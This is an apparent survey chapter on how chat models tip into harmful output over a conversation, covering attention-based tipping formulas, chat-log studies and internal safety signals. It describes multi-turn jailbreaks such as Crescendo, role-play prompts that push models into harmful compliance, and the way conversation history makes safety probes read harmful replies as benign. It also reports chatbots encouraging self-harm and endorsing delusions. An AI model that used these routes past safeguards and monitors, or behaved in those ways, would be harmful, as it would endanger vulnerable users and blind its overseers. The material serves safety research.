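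Suppose the input consists of items $P_1, P_2, \dots$ and the model has since produced *n* outputs of type B. The latest item is a B, so B supplies the query. The head gives each prompt item a weight proportional to $e^{P_i\cdot B/T}$ and each earlier B a weight proportional to $e^{B\cdot B/T}$. The effective temperature *T* does the job of $\sqrt{d_k}$ in the ordinary attention formula: the lower it is, the more attention goes to the highest-scoring items. The weighted average of all the items is the context vector:

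$$c=\frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_i P_i\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}+n\,B\,e^{B\cdot B/T}\right]$$

where *Z* is the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights add up to 1. The model then produces whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with *c*. It stays with B as long as $c\cdot B > c\cdot D$, which, after multiplying through by *Z*, becomes

$$\sum_i (P_i\cdot B-P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T} \;>\; n\,(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}$$

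The left side measures how strongly the prompt favours desirable output, and it stays fixed while the model writes. If $B\cdot D$ is larger than $B\cdot B$, the right side grows with every desirable output. The model switches once the right side catches up:

$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B-P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

The result is rounded up to a whole number, and a negative result counts as zero. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, February 2026) gives the formula in this form. The 2025 original subtracts the number of good words in the prompt as a separate term, which is equivalent because a desirable item uses up one unit of *n\** whether the user or the model wrote it.

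The February paper includes a two-dimensional example with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). Take an effective temperature of 1 and a prompt consisting of one A. The dot product of A with B is 0.32 and with D is 0.21, so the first output is desirable. But $B\cdot D$ is 0.72 and $B\cdot B$ only 0.64, so that output pulls the context towards D more than towards B. The formula gives

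$$n^*=\frac{0.11\,e^{0.32}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}}=0.9985$$

which rounds up to 1. A direct calculation agrees. After the first B, the head puts 42% of its attention on A and 58% on B. The context's dot product with D is then 0.50546, just above the 0.50538 for B, and the output tips. It stays tipped, because $D\cdot D$ (1.06) is larger than $D\cdot B$.

Johnson and Huo's first paper describes the cause as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". Each new B reduces the prompt's share of attention, just as extra tokens diluted the weight on "cannot" in the earlier example. In this setup, only the prompt keeps the model producing B. Once the prompt's share falls below a threshold, here 42.1%, the model switches to D. The desirable outputs cause the switch, without any pressure from the user.

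### Three regimes and what training could change

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, a paper from May of that year, sort the outcomes into three regimes. They replace the prompt with a general vector C for the conversation so far and define

$$x=C\cdot(D-B)$$

If *x* is positive, the conversation already favours D and the model tips immediately (*n\** = 0). If *x* is negative and $B\cdot D$ exceeds $B\cdot B$, the model tips after a delay. If *x* is negative and $B\cdot D$ is smaller than $B\cdot B$, each desirable output moves the model further from tipping, so it never tips.

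Training can move a model from one regime to another by changing the vectors. The table below varies D and holds A, B and the effective temperature fixed. The first row uses the published vectors. The other three positions of D are illustrative and don't come from any model.

| Position of D | A·B − A·D | B·D − B·B | Value before rounding | *n\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.5) | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.9985 | 1 |
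| (0.82, 0.5) | 0.142 | 0.016 | 6.44 | 7 |
| (0.78, 0.5) | 0.158 | −0.016 | none | never tips |
| (0.90, 0.1) | −0.010 | 0.080 | −0.09 | 0 |

Suppose fine-tuning moved D from the second position to the first. The number of safe outputs before the first harmful one would fall from seven to one. A test of only the first output would not detect this change, because that output would be desirable in both versions.

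The results are very sensitive to the position of D. Moving D by 0.04, from the second position to the third, increases the number of desirable outputs from seven to unlimited. In the first row, changing D's second coordinate from 0.500 to 0.501 raises *n\** from 1 to 2. A small side effect of fine-tuning could therefore change the result a great deal, but so could a small error in measuring the basins.

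Delayed tipping also requires D to be longer than B. If they had the same length, $B\cdot D$ could never exceed $B\cdot B$, and a model that began with B would stay there. In the example, D has a length of about 1.03 and B has a length of 0.8. Real transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors, so whether D is longer than B may depend on where in the network they are measured. The February paper uses the raw vectors, lengths included, and reports that differences based on angle alone are usually 10 to 100 times smaller.

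Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, also suggest "gap cooling", which widens the gap between the two leading candidates when it gets too small while the model is running. They report that it improved the performance of GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model, on a simple benchmark.

### Recomputing the forecast at each turn

The sum in the formula can cover a whole conversation. In the chat version, Johnson and Huo add each new message and reply to the context and recalculate *x* and *n\**, so the forecast changes from turn to turn.

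With the vectors above, a history of two A items gives an *n\** of 2. The February paper then inserts two items of a new type, C. *n\** falls to 1 if C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, and rises to 4 if C is (−0.2, −0.2), which leans away. An item at right angles to both B and D has no effect. The 2025 paper concludes from this that saying "please" to a chatbot should hardly change *n\**, because polite words have little to do with the subject.

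An undesirable reply in the history has a much larger effect. Adding one D to a history of one A changes the numerator from 0.15 to −0.55, and the next output is undesirable. The theory therefore suggests how one partly harmful reply could make another more likely.

Converting *n\** into a number of safe turns also requires knowing how long the replies are. If the forecast is seven desirable sentences, a four-sentence reply is safe but a ten-sentence reply is not. By this logic, fine-tuning that only made replies longer could reduce the number of safe turns without changing B or D.

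In the February paper's examples, GPT-2's answers to questions about vaccines, hurting people or self-harm switched between desirable and undesirable depending on what the user had asked earlier about the shape of the Earth. The examples were selected, and the paper does not report how often the switch happens.

### From one attention head to a full network

A chat model has dozens of layers, each with many heads, learned query, key and value matrices, and feed-forward layers. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, July 2026) extends the derivation to any number of attention layers. Its model keeps the residual stream but still leaves out the feed-forward layers and the rescaling, and it uses one head per layer with no learned matrices.

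Each layer then adds to every position a weighted mix of that position and the earlier ones. Because the weights add up to 1, the total amount of material at each position doubles with every layer and reaches $2^t$ after *t* layers. If $L_n$ is the amount at position *n* that comes from the prompt, tipping occurs when

$$\frac{L_{n^*+1}}{2^t}=\frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

The left side is the share of the prompt that remains in the model's state. For the vectors above, the right side is 0.08/0.19, or 42.1%, the same threshold as for the single head. Depth changes how fast the prompt's share falls as the output grows. In Huo and Johnson's worked example, adding layers delays tipping, but the delay stops growing after the first few layers.

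They explain this with attention disorder, a measure of how widely a token spreads its attention. If a token at position *q* gives weight $H_k$ to the token at position *k*, its disorder is

$$S=-\frac{1}{\ln q}\sum_{k\le q}H_k\ln H_k$$

Disorder is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. It involves no randomness, since the same input always produces the same weights. When disorder is low, each token attends almost only to itself, so additional layers have little to mix. In a stack of up to 20 layers, about five then determine the result. When disorder is high, every layer mixes more of the prompt back in, and *n\** keeps growing with depth.

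Huo and Johnson tested part of this on GPT-2 with 360 prompts. They forced every token to attend only to itself, one layer at a time, and checked how this changed the repeating cycles that GPT-2's output tends to fall into. The cycles changed least when the layer already had low disorder. In high-disorder layers, the same intervention often reduced the output to a single repeated token. The experiment measured repetition, not harm, but it suggests that fine-tuning could also move *n\** by changing how widely attention spreads, even if B and D stay the same. None of the paper's experiments measured this.

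The May paper tests whether the simplified head's behavior holds when the missing parts are added. Johnson and Huo put the example vectors through a complete transformer block, with ten heads, rescaling and a feed-forward layer, and repeated this with 50 sets of random weights. The bare head tips at step 4. The full block tipped at step 5 in 40 of the 50 runs, and at 5.1 on average. But the attention weights in these runs were the simple ones plus a little noise, so the result shows that the mechanism withstands small disturbances, not that it works with the weights a model learns in training.

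The best evidence for trained weights comes from Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. Johnson and Huo ran the question "Is the Earth flat?" through it with six desirable and six undesirable example phrases, and measured *x* at every layer. In the first few layers, *x* was close to zero and slightly negative, which favours the desirable answer. It rose from the third layer on, and by the last measured layer it was 405 times its early size and favoured the undesirable answer. Across the study's three contested prompts, *x* grew 327- to 405-fold. It grew only 25-fold for a factual control, "What is the capital of France?"

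Johnson and Huo conclude that the distinction between the two answers is not already present in the input vectors and that the model builds it as it processes the text. Some of the growth is probably due to vectors getting longer from layer to layer, since that alone increases a raw dot product. The far smaller growth for the control suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. The direction from B to D overlaps only partly with the refusal direction on the contested prompts and hardly at all on the control, so the two directions are not the same.

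Johnson and Huo (2026) published a version of the theory in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* reports that the gaps between competing dot products grow up to 617-fold through the layers of open models. Johnson and Huo call their picture "extremely simplified" and compare it to using a paper plane to explain aviation.

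### Tests on open models

For the February paper, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six open models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They gave each model three contested prompts, "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", for 18 combinations of model and prompt. The models always output the most probable next token. The formula was right in 16 cases, compared with 13 for always guessing immediate tipping.

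That is a thin margin. The paper's significance test (p = 0.0007) compares 16 out of 18 with a coin toss, which is the wrong baseline when most cases tip immediately. A rule that is right 72% of the time would get at least 16 of 18 independent cases right about 9% of the time by luck. The cases also aren't independent, since they reuse three prompts and several of the models are closely related.

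The May paper adds Pythia-12B and reports that the formula predicted the correct regime, immediate or delayed, in 19 of 21 cases. The same example phrases worked without any tuning on a model about 100 times larger than the smallest one, which counts in the formula's favor. The main text again compares the score only with the 50% expected from guessing.

A larger problem is how Johnson and Huo define a correct prediction. To make a forecast, they let the model write one token and predict immediate tipping if the resulting vector has a larger dot product with D than with B. For the token-level observation, they let the model keep writing and record the first step at which the same comparison favours D. The prediction and the observation are the same calculation at the first step, so they are almost guaranteed to agree on immediate tipping, and only the few delayed cases test the formula itself.

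A separate check avoids this circularity. Anthropic's Claude classified 704 sentences from the six smaller models, and human labels agreed with it throughout. The sentence labels matched the vector-based detection of undesirable output in 16 of 18 cases. However, both mismatches were false alarms, and the main text doesn't give the number of cases where both methods found nothing undesirable. If there were none, a rule that flagged every case would have done just as well. The label "undesirable" also covered off-topic or garbled sentences, which small models often produce.

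Both false alarms involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares nearly all its words with "The Earth is flat", so their averaged vectors lie close together. This could be a serious weakness in a safety tool, because refusals often mention what the model is refusing to do. "I can't explain how to make a poison" may well fall near the harmful basin. If fine-tuning changed only how a model words its refusals, the measured *n\** might change even though the model was as safe as before.

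Each basin depends on six phrases that the researchers chose. When Johnson and Huo resampled the phrases, the confidence intervals for many combinations of model and prompt included zero, so the direction of the effect was uncertain in those cases. They rely instead on its consistency across models, since the effect had the same direction in all six for the Earth and vaccine prompts. They also report that larger phrase sets gave stable results.

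All seven models are base models, so none has been trained to refuse requests. The tests also always chose the most probable token, which is unlike normal use. In a later paper, *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, the same physicists (Johnson, Huo and Li, 2026) generated 12,000 continuations from 11 base models at different decoding temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Most of the output was repetitive below a temperature of about 0.5, but at 1, a common setting, 93% on average was free of repetition. Some of the tipping in the earlier tests may therefore reflect the known tendency of small models to get stuck in a loop.

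The same study contains the group's most direct evidence that the position of a model's internal state influences what it writes next. In Llama-3.1-70B, Johnson and colleagues found a direction that separated repetitive from varied text. On 140 fresh texts, the average position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of repetition, which fell to 0.57 after controlling for temperature. Pushing the model's state along the direction as it wrote increased repetition, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Nobody has shown the same for harmful output and the axis from B to D.

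### Evidence from real conversations

Testing the multi-turn version requires long conversations, which Johnson and Huo found in a collection assembled at Stanford. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages, or about seven turns, per conversation. Most of the chats (81%) were with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o.

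A language model labelled every message with codes such as "endorses a delusion" or "claims to be sentient". Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. Moore and colleagues read every message that the labelling model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed that 69 of them were. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

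In their May paper, Johnson and Huo use the codes to classify messages as desirable or undesirable. They then estimate what predicts an undesirable reply, using 207,443 chatbot replies that followed at least one earlier message.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.727 | 3.478 to 6.424 |
| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.704 | 1.749 to 4.181 |
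| Length of the conversation so far | 1.036 | 0.917 to 1.170 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Johnson and Huo argue that this pattern fits their theory and rules out the main alternatives. Length would matter if models simply degraded as conversations grew, and the latest message would have the largest effect if it were the only one that counted. They add that they published the original formula 11 months before the Stanford data appeared.

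The data support the modest conclusion that undesirable content tends to follow undesirable content, but they give much less support to the formula. The regression uses labels on messages, not internal vectors, as Johnson and Huo acknowledge, so it never calculates *n\**. Any lasting difference between conversations would produce a similar pattern. For example, a person deep in a delusion will steer many messages towards it, so the early messages will predict the later ones even if the model's past replies have no influence. Johnson and Huo also shuffled the labels within each conversation and found that undesirable replies cluster more than chance would explain, but this could be because conversations often stay on one topic for several messages.

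The labels may add to the effect. The labelling model's input included the three preceding messages, so a delusional message could make it more likely to label the next one as delusional. Its agreement with human readers was moderate overall (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa was only 0.08 for one code.

To estimate the effect of length, the regression compares long and short conversations with the same share of undesirable content. If long conversations go wrong because such content builds up, holding its share constant hides that effect. Moore and colleagues found romantic messages and claims of sentience much more often in longer conversations, but the direction of causation is unclear because such messages may also keep people talking. The odds ratios can't be ranked by size because they refer to different things: a share of past content, a yes-or-no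 feature of one message, and a length.

The main text of the April 2025 paper covers only the words in a single response from a single attention head. It does not explicitly include the three conversation-level predictions, though they follow if the whole chat is treated as one long prompt. The theory's most distinctive claim, that a run of good replies can cause a bad one, is also untested here. In a survival curve, this effect would appear as a hazard that rises while the conversation is still going well.

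The link to commercial chatbots is based on two studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. For *Fake Friend* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025), researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs and sent each one 20 times to the model behind ChatGPT. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. They also posed as 13-year-olds and worked through the prompts in three long conversations.

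The 53% comes from prompts sent one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether output turns harmful as a conversation goes on. The study's comparison between conversations and separate prompts is more relevant. In the conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer, while only 36 did so even once in 20 attempts when sent separately. This may be an effect of conversation history, but the researchers also rephrased requests that ChatGPT had refused, for example by adding that they were "for a presentation". The Center for Countering Digital Hate itself suggests that hidden instructions or settings in the ChatGPT app may have made the model more compliant there.

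Johnson and Huo match features of this study to parts of their formula. For example, harm rates that vary by topic correspond to different values of *x*, and answers that become steadily worse correspond to self-reinforcing D content. These matches are loose, because almost any account of chatbot failures would allow for differences between topics, and the researchers had drawn up their list of prompts in advance, which may explain part of the escalation. Johnson and Huo had no access to ChatGPT's internal vectors, so they calculated *x* for eight of the prompts in Pythia-12B. The sign was as predicted for all eight, but they mention no comparison in their main text with prompts that ChatGPT had handled safely.

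The second study, *Killer Apps*, tested ten chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers spent November and December 2025 posing as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios about planning attacks. Johnson and Huo's May paper describes the test as a four-stage escalation and treats each stage as new content added to the context. It reports harmful response rates from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. The wide range of harmful response rates suggests that training and product design greatly affect how a chatbot responds, even if all ten can fail.

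### Can training abolish tipping?

Johnson and Huo argue that alignment training cannot rule out tipping. In their February paper, they accept that methods such as RLHF or DPO can move B and D far enough apart to make desirable output permanent for particular content. But they argue that training leaves the dot-product competition in place, so a new subject or a hostile prompt that restores the inequality needed for tipping will bring it back.

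Fine-tuning leaves the architecture in place, so the model still uses dot products to score every candidate for the next token, good or bad. That harmful text is among the candidates doesn't mean it will ever be selected.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that some input will always put the model on the harmful side. This is true in the simplified head. For any B and D, a context vector that points from B towards D makes *x* positive, so a user who could supply any vector could tip the model. In a full network, however, users supply text, and the trained layers determine which internal states that text can produce. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee tipping. For example, a transformer trained to answer "I can't help with that" to everything would still have dot-product attention, but no prompt would make it harmful.

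Whether a useful model can be made equally secure is an empirical question. The failures of commercial chatbots show that current training is incomplete, as almost everyone accepts, but they would look much the same if Johnson and Huo's mechanism were wrong. To keep turns safe, it would also be enough for training to push *n\** beyond the length of any reply to the prompts people actually send. The February paper lists this as one way to prevent tipping.

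The claim that training shifts *n\** has had less scrutiny than the claim that training can't eliminate tipping, though it matters more to anyone who fine-tunes a model. The main texts of these papers don't report *n\** for the same model before and after fine-tuning or editing. Johnson and Huo point out that both GPT-2 and today's chatbots tip, but these systems differ in size, data and design as well as in safety training. The July paper cites legal commentary and a physics paper by Bhattacharjee and Lee on attention in GPT-2 as signs of outside interest, but it cites no independent test of the tipping forecast. A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could use the same phrases to measure the basins separately in an open base model and its instruct version, then compare each forecast with the number of sentences that version writes before a harmful one.

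## Signals inside the model as a conversation proceeds

A safe-turn count records when a model failed, but not whether its internal state had been changing beforehand. Researchers look for such changes mainly in the residual stream, where they measure how close the model's state is to states associated with refusal, harmful content or a particular character, and in the attention layers, where they measure how much weight the model still gives to earlier instructions. If one of these signals changed several turns before the first unsafe reply, a developer could use it as a warning, or check whether fine-tuning had made it change sooner.

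### Directions, projections and probes

Researchers usually extract a direction as they do a steering vector, by subtracting one average from another. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, sorted harmful prompts into those a model refused and those it answered. They recorded the residual-stream vector $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at the last token before the reply, averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference:

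$$v=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{comp}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{comp}}}h(x)$$

Here $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of refused prompts and $D_{\text{comp}}$ the set of answered ones. Dividing *v* by its length gives a unit vector *r*, the refusal direction. The projection of any later state *h* onto *r* is the dot product $h\cdot r$.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the average was (4, 3) for refused prompts and (1, −1) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *r* is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project to 4.8 and −0.2. Three states from one conversation might then look like this:

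| Turn | State *h* | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 9 | (6, −2) | 2.0 | 0.32 |

By turn 5, the state *h* has moved from near the average for refused prompts to near the average for answered ones. By turn 9, *h* has doubled in length without changing direction. This doubles the projection, which looks like a partial recovery, but the cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of *h*, stays the same. Some studies report the projection and others the cosine similarity, so their figures aren't interchangeable.

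The model's internal state just before it replies can help predict the reply. An average of the state over the reply's tokens instead describes text the model has already written, and it may barely change if a long, otherwise harmless reply contains one dangerous sentence.

A model also has more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted 11 of them, for prompts that a model should decline because they are harmful, lack necessary information or ask for something it can't do, among other reasons. In Google's instruct model Gemma-2-9B-IT, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them to the residual stream had much the same effect, making the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. When the researchers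 removed the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A falling projection on one refusal direction therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost every tendency to refuse. A refusal direction can also shift during fine-tuning, as *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports, so the original model's direction may not suit the fine-tuned model.

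A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. The linear kind estimates a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* to label as many examples as possible correctly, whereas a difference of means depends only on two averages. In the example above, a refusal probe with weights *r* and offset −2.3, which puts the boundary halfway between the averages, would give refusal a probability of 0.85 at turn 1 and 0.21 at turn 5. Training would usually produce different weights, because some dimensions vary a lot within each group and so are weak predictors of the label. A probe can also be a small neural network with a curved boundary, which has no single direction.

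The linear probes in *NeuroBreak* (2025), trained on 3,600 examples, identified harmful content with 76% accuracy in the early layers and up to 93% in later ones. Probes also need little enough computation to run on every token of a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

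High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the labelled examples. It doesn't show that this information affects whether the model refuses, or that the probe will work on conversations unlike its training data.

### The same reply with more history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, used probes to investigate why conversations defeat a defence that works against single prompts. The Microsoft team compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had hardened by circuit-breaker training. This is a kind of fine-tuning that penalises any remaining similarity between the hardened model's vectors for harmful exchanges and the original model's:

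$$\text{loss}=\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_{\text{original}},h_{\text{hardened}})\bigr)$$

The penalty reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles. A second term keeps the vectors for harmless exchanges close to their original values. When the hardened model starts a harmful reply, the change should disrupt that reply, and in one of the paper's examples the output becomes gibberish.

The attack, called Crescendo, opens with harmless-looking questions and builds on the model's answers until it reaches the harmful request. Bullwinkel and colleagues automated 20 attempts at each of ten requests, with up to ten turns per attempt. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of trials against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks they had not trained against.

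The two percentages for the hardened model come from different attacks and different judges, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure the effect of extra turns. The comparison with the original model is fairer and shows a modest, uneven benefit from the hardening. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a request about improvised incendiary weapons, but hardly changed for several other requests and rose for one. Some of these rates are impossible with exactly 20 trials, so a few trials seem to be missing. The team also found that the automatic scorer did not always follow its own definition of success. Even so, the result is a clear warning against checking a safety fine-tune only with single prompts.

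Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations of reply tokens from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. On held-out data, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. The paper's description suggests that the team split the data by token, not by reply. If so, tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test data, which would make the probes look more accurate than they are on new replies.

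The researchers then took the final harmful reply from each of five successful manual attacks. They ran each reply through the models with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on back to the start of the conversation. Since the reply's words stayed the same, any change in its vectors had to come from the conversation history.

The probes generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens harmful as the researchers included more of the conversation history. The biggest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last turn, though one of the five conversations didn't follow this pattern. In both models, when the whole conversation was included, the reply's vectors were closer to those of harmless exchanges than to those of harmful ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in the attack contains too little explicit harm to move the model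 out of a "benign" region, so the model keeps complying until the harmful answer is complete.

This experiment starts at the end of the conversation and adds progressively earlier turns. It doesn't track the model's state from the first turn to the last, so it can't show at which turn the model became likely to comply, or whether a probe would have given any warning.

The researchers used two variations to test which part of the history matters. In one, they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message. The probe readings were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The effect evidently came from the accumulated content, and the division into turns and the markers that show who wrote each message made little difference.

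In the other variation, the researchers prevented the final reply from attending to the model's previous replies. In some conversations, the probes then labelled more of the final reply harmful, so the previous replies had been making it look less harmful to the probes. In others, the labels hardly changed, and the user's messages probably had more influence. Replacing the history with a direct harmful request always increased how much of the reply was labelled harmful. The earlier experiments on task performance showed that a model's past replies can affect later ones, and this test shows that they can also affect a signal related to safety. But the final reply was fixed, so the test doesn't show that the model would have refused without its earlier replies.

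The probes may also have been detecting some difference other than harmfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They were trained only on single exchanges, so any long conversation differed from their training data. A useful control would place the same harmful reply after a long, unrelated conversation. If the reading fell just as far, the drop would be due to the length or format of the input rather than the gradual approach of the attack.

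A longer conversation history can make an attack detector more accurate. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that scores the user's messages. When the detector read each message together with the earlier ones, its accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3%, the share of harmless conversations it flagged fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, and it missed slightly fewer attacks. The history therefore contains evidence of an attack, which a probe trained on single turns may not have learned to use.

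### Drift away from the assistant character

A model can also go wrong without an attacker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model gradually stops behaving as it usually does. They used the open instruct models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. Each character had five versions of the instruction and answered 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A judge model picked out the replies in which the model had fully taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the residual stream over their tokens. They did the same for replies that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

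$$a=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the mean of the role averages. A high projection means that the model is close to its default character.

The axis seems to capture a general feature of how the models represent characters. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the direction along which the characters varied most was above 0.71, and the characters' positions along that direction were similar in all three models. When Lu and colleagues ran the same replies through the base version of Gemma, they found nearly the same pattern of variation. This suggests that safety training places the model on an existing axis. If so, further training might move the model along it.

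To study drift, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to describe its inner experience, or asked for a particular literary voice tended to produce the lowest projections.

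Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. If that's right, a practical question could bring the model back, and the average falls over a therapy-like conversation largely because the messages become more emotional, rather than because small changes accumulate, as the word "drift" suggests. The history still matters indirectly, since each message follows from what came before.

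Lu and colleagues then tested whether position on the axis predicts harm. They created 2,750 opening turns in which the model played some role while answering an ordinary question, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The lower the model's position in its first reply, the more often its second reply tended to be harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that position accounted for, about 15% to 27%. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. Further away, the rate of harm depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

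This is one of the few results that link an internal signal at one turn to harm at the next. But the role instruction was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so it may have caused both the low projection and the harmful reply. The experiment also used assigned roles, and a model that drifts during a long conversation about grief may behave differently.

Steering provides better evidence of a causal link. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts led to harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end substantially reduced the harmful replies. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Pushing the activations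 the other way made harmful replies slightly more common.

Moving the model along the axis therefore changes how often it does harm, at least under this kind of attack. This does not establish that drift along the axis causes the failures seen in long conversations. The closest evidence for that comes from case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B came to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and activation capping, a form of steering that sets a lower limit on the projection, mitigated the failure.

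Projections on such an axis are also hard to compare across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the average projection on a similar direction was 47.0 for languages with plentiful training data, 37.0 for a middle group and 20.3 for those with little data. An alarm with a threshold set in English could therefore go off just because the user switches language. Comparisons between two versions of a model could be misleading for the same reason if fine-tuning has changed the language or style of the replies.

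### Refusal signals after a harmless turn

Kwon and colleagues measured a refusal signal before and after adding a turn, which few studies have done. Their signal is the cosine similarity between the model's state just before the reply and the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. Their steering method switches on when this average is above zero.

Researchers ran each of 200 harmful prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once on its own and once after a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer. The signal was positive for 93.0% of the prompts on their own and for 89.5% after the harmless turn, a net loss of seven prompts. Nearly all of the loss came from one of the two prompt sets, where the share fell from 94% to 88%. In the other, it fell from 92% to 91%.

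One ordinary turn therefore did little to the signal. But the test checks only whether the average was above zero, so it would not detect a fall from strongly positive to weakly positive. It also ends after two turns and does not check whether the model then refused. In an adversarial conversation, the history can matter a lot. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), removing the dialogue history from a multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the rate of safety failures by 25.5%, though this figure measures the model's replies, not a refusal signal.

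Such a signal is easy to misread. Kwon and colleagues also tracked it at one layer while their method steered replies from a refusal towards a safe alternative. The cosine similarity began at 0.08 to 0.10, crossed zero after about 25 tokens and settled near −0.05. The fall coincided with the model's switch from refusing to offering harmless help. It could look like a loss of safety to someone monitoring the signal in the middle of a reply, so comparisons between turns should use the same token position in each.

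### Attention to the system prompt

Much of the interest in attention goes back to a 2024 paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They tested how long a chat model follows its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Two copies of Llama-2-chat-70B with different system prompts talked to each other for eight turns. At each turn, the researchers replaced the latest user message with a test question and scored the answer automatically, for example by checking whether a model told to reply in French still did so.

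In 200 conversations, the model followed its own instructions less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the instructions given to the model playing the user, though it had never seen them and could only pick them up from that model's messages.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens. This total stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it shrink gradually as the text grew. They suggest that the model's own words resemble what is already in the context, while a user's messages bring in new material that competes for attention.

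The published plot shows a single attention head in Llama-2-7B over 12 conversations, while the behavioural results come from the 70-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues say that the decline in attention and the loss of the instructions are only correlated.

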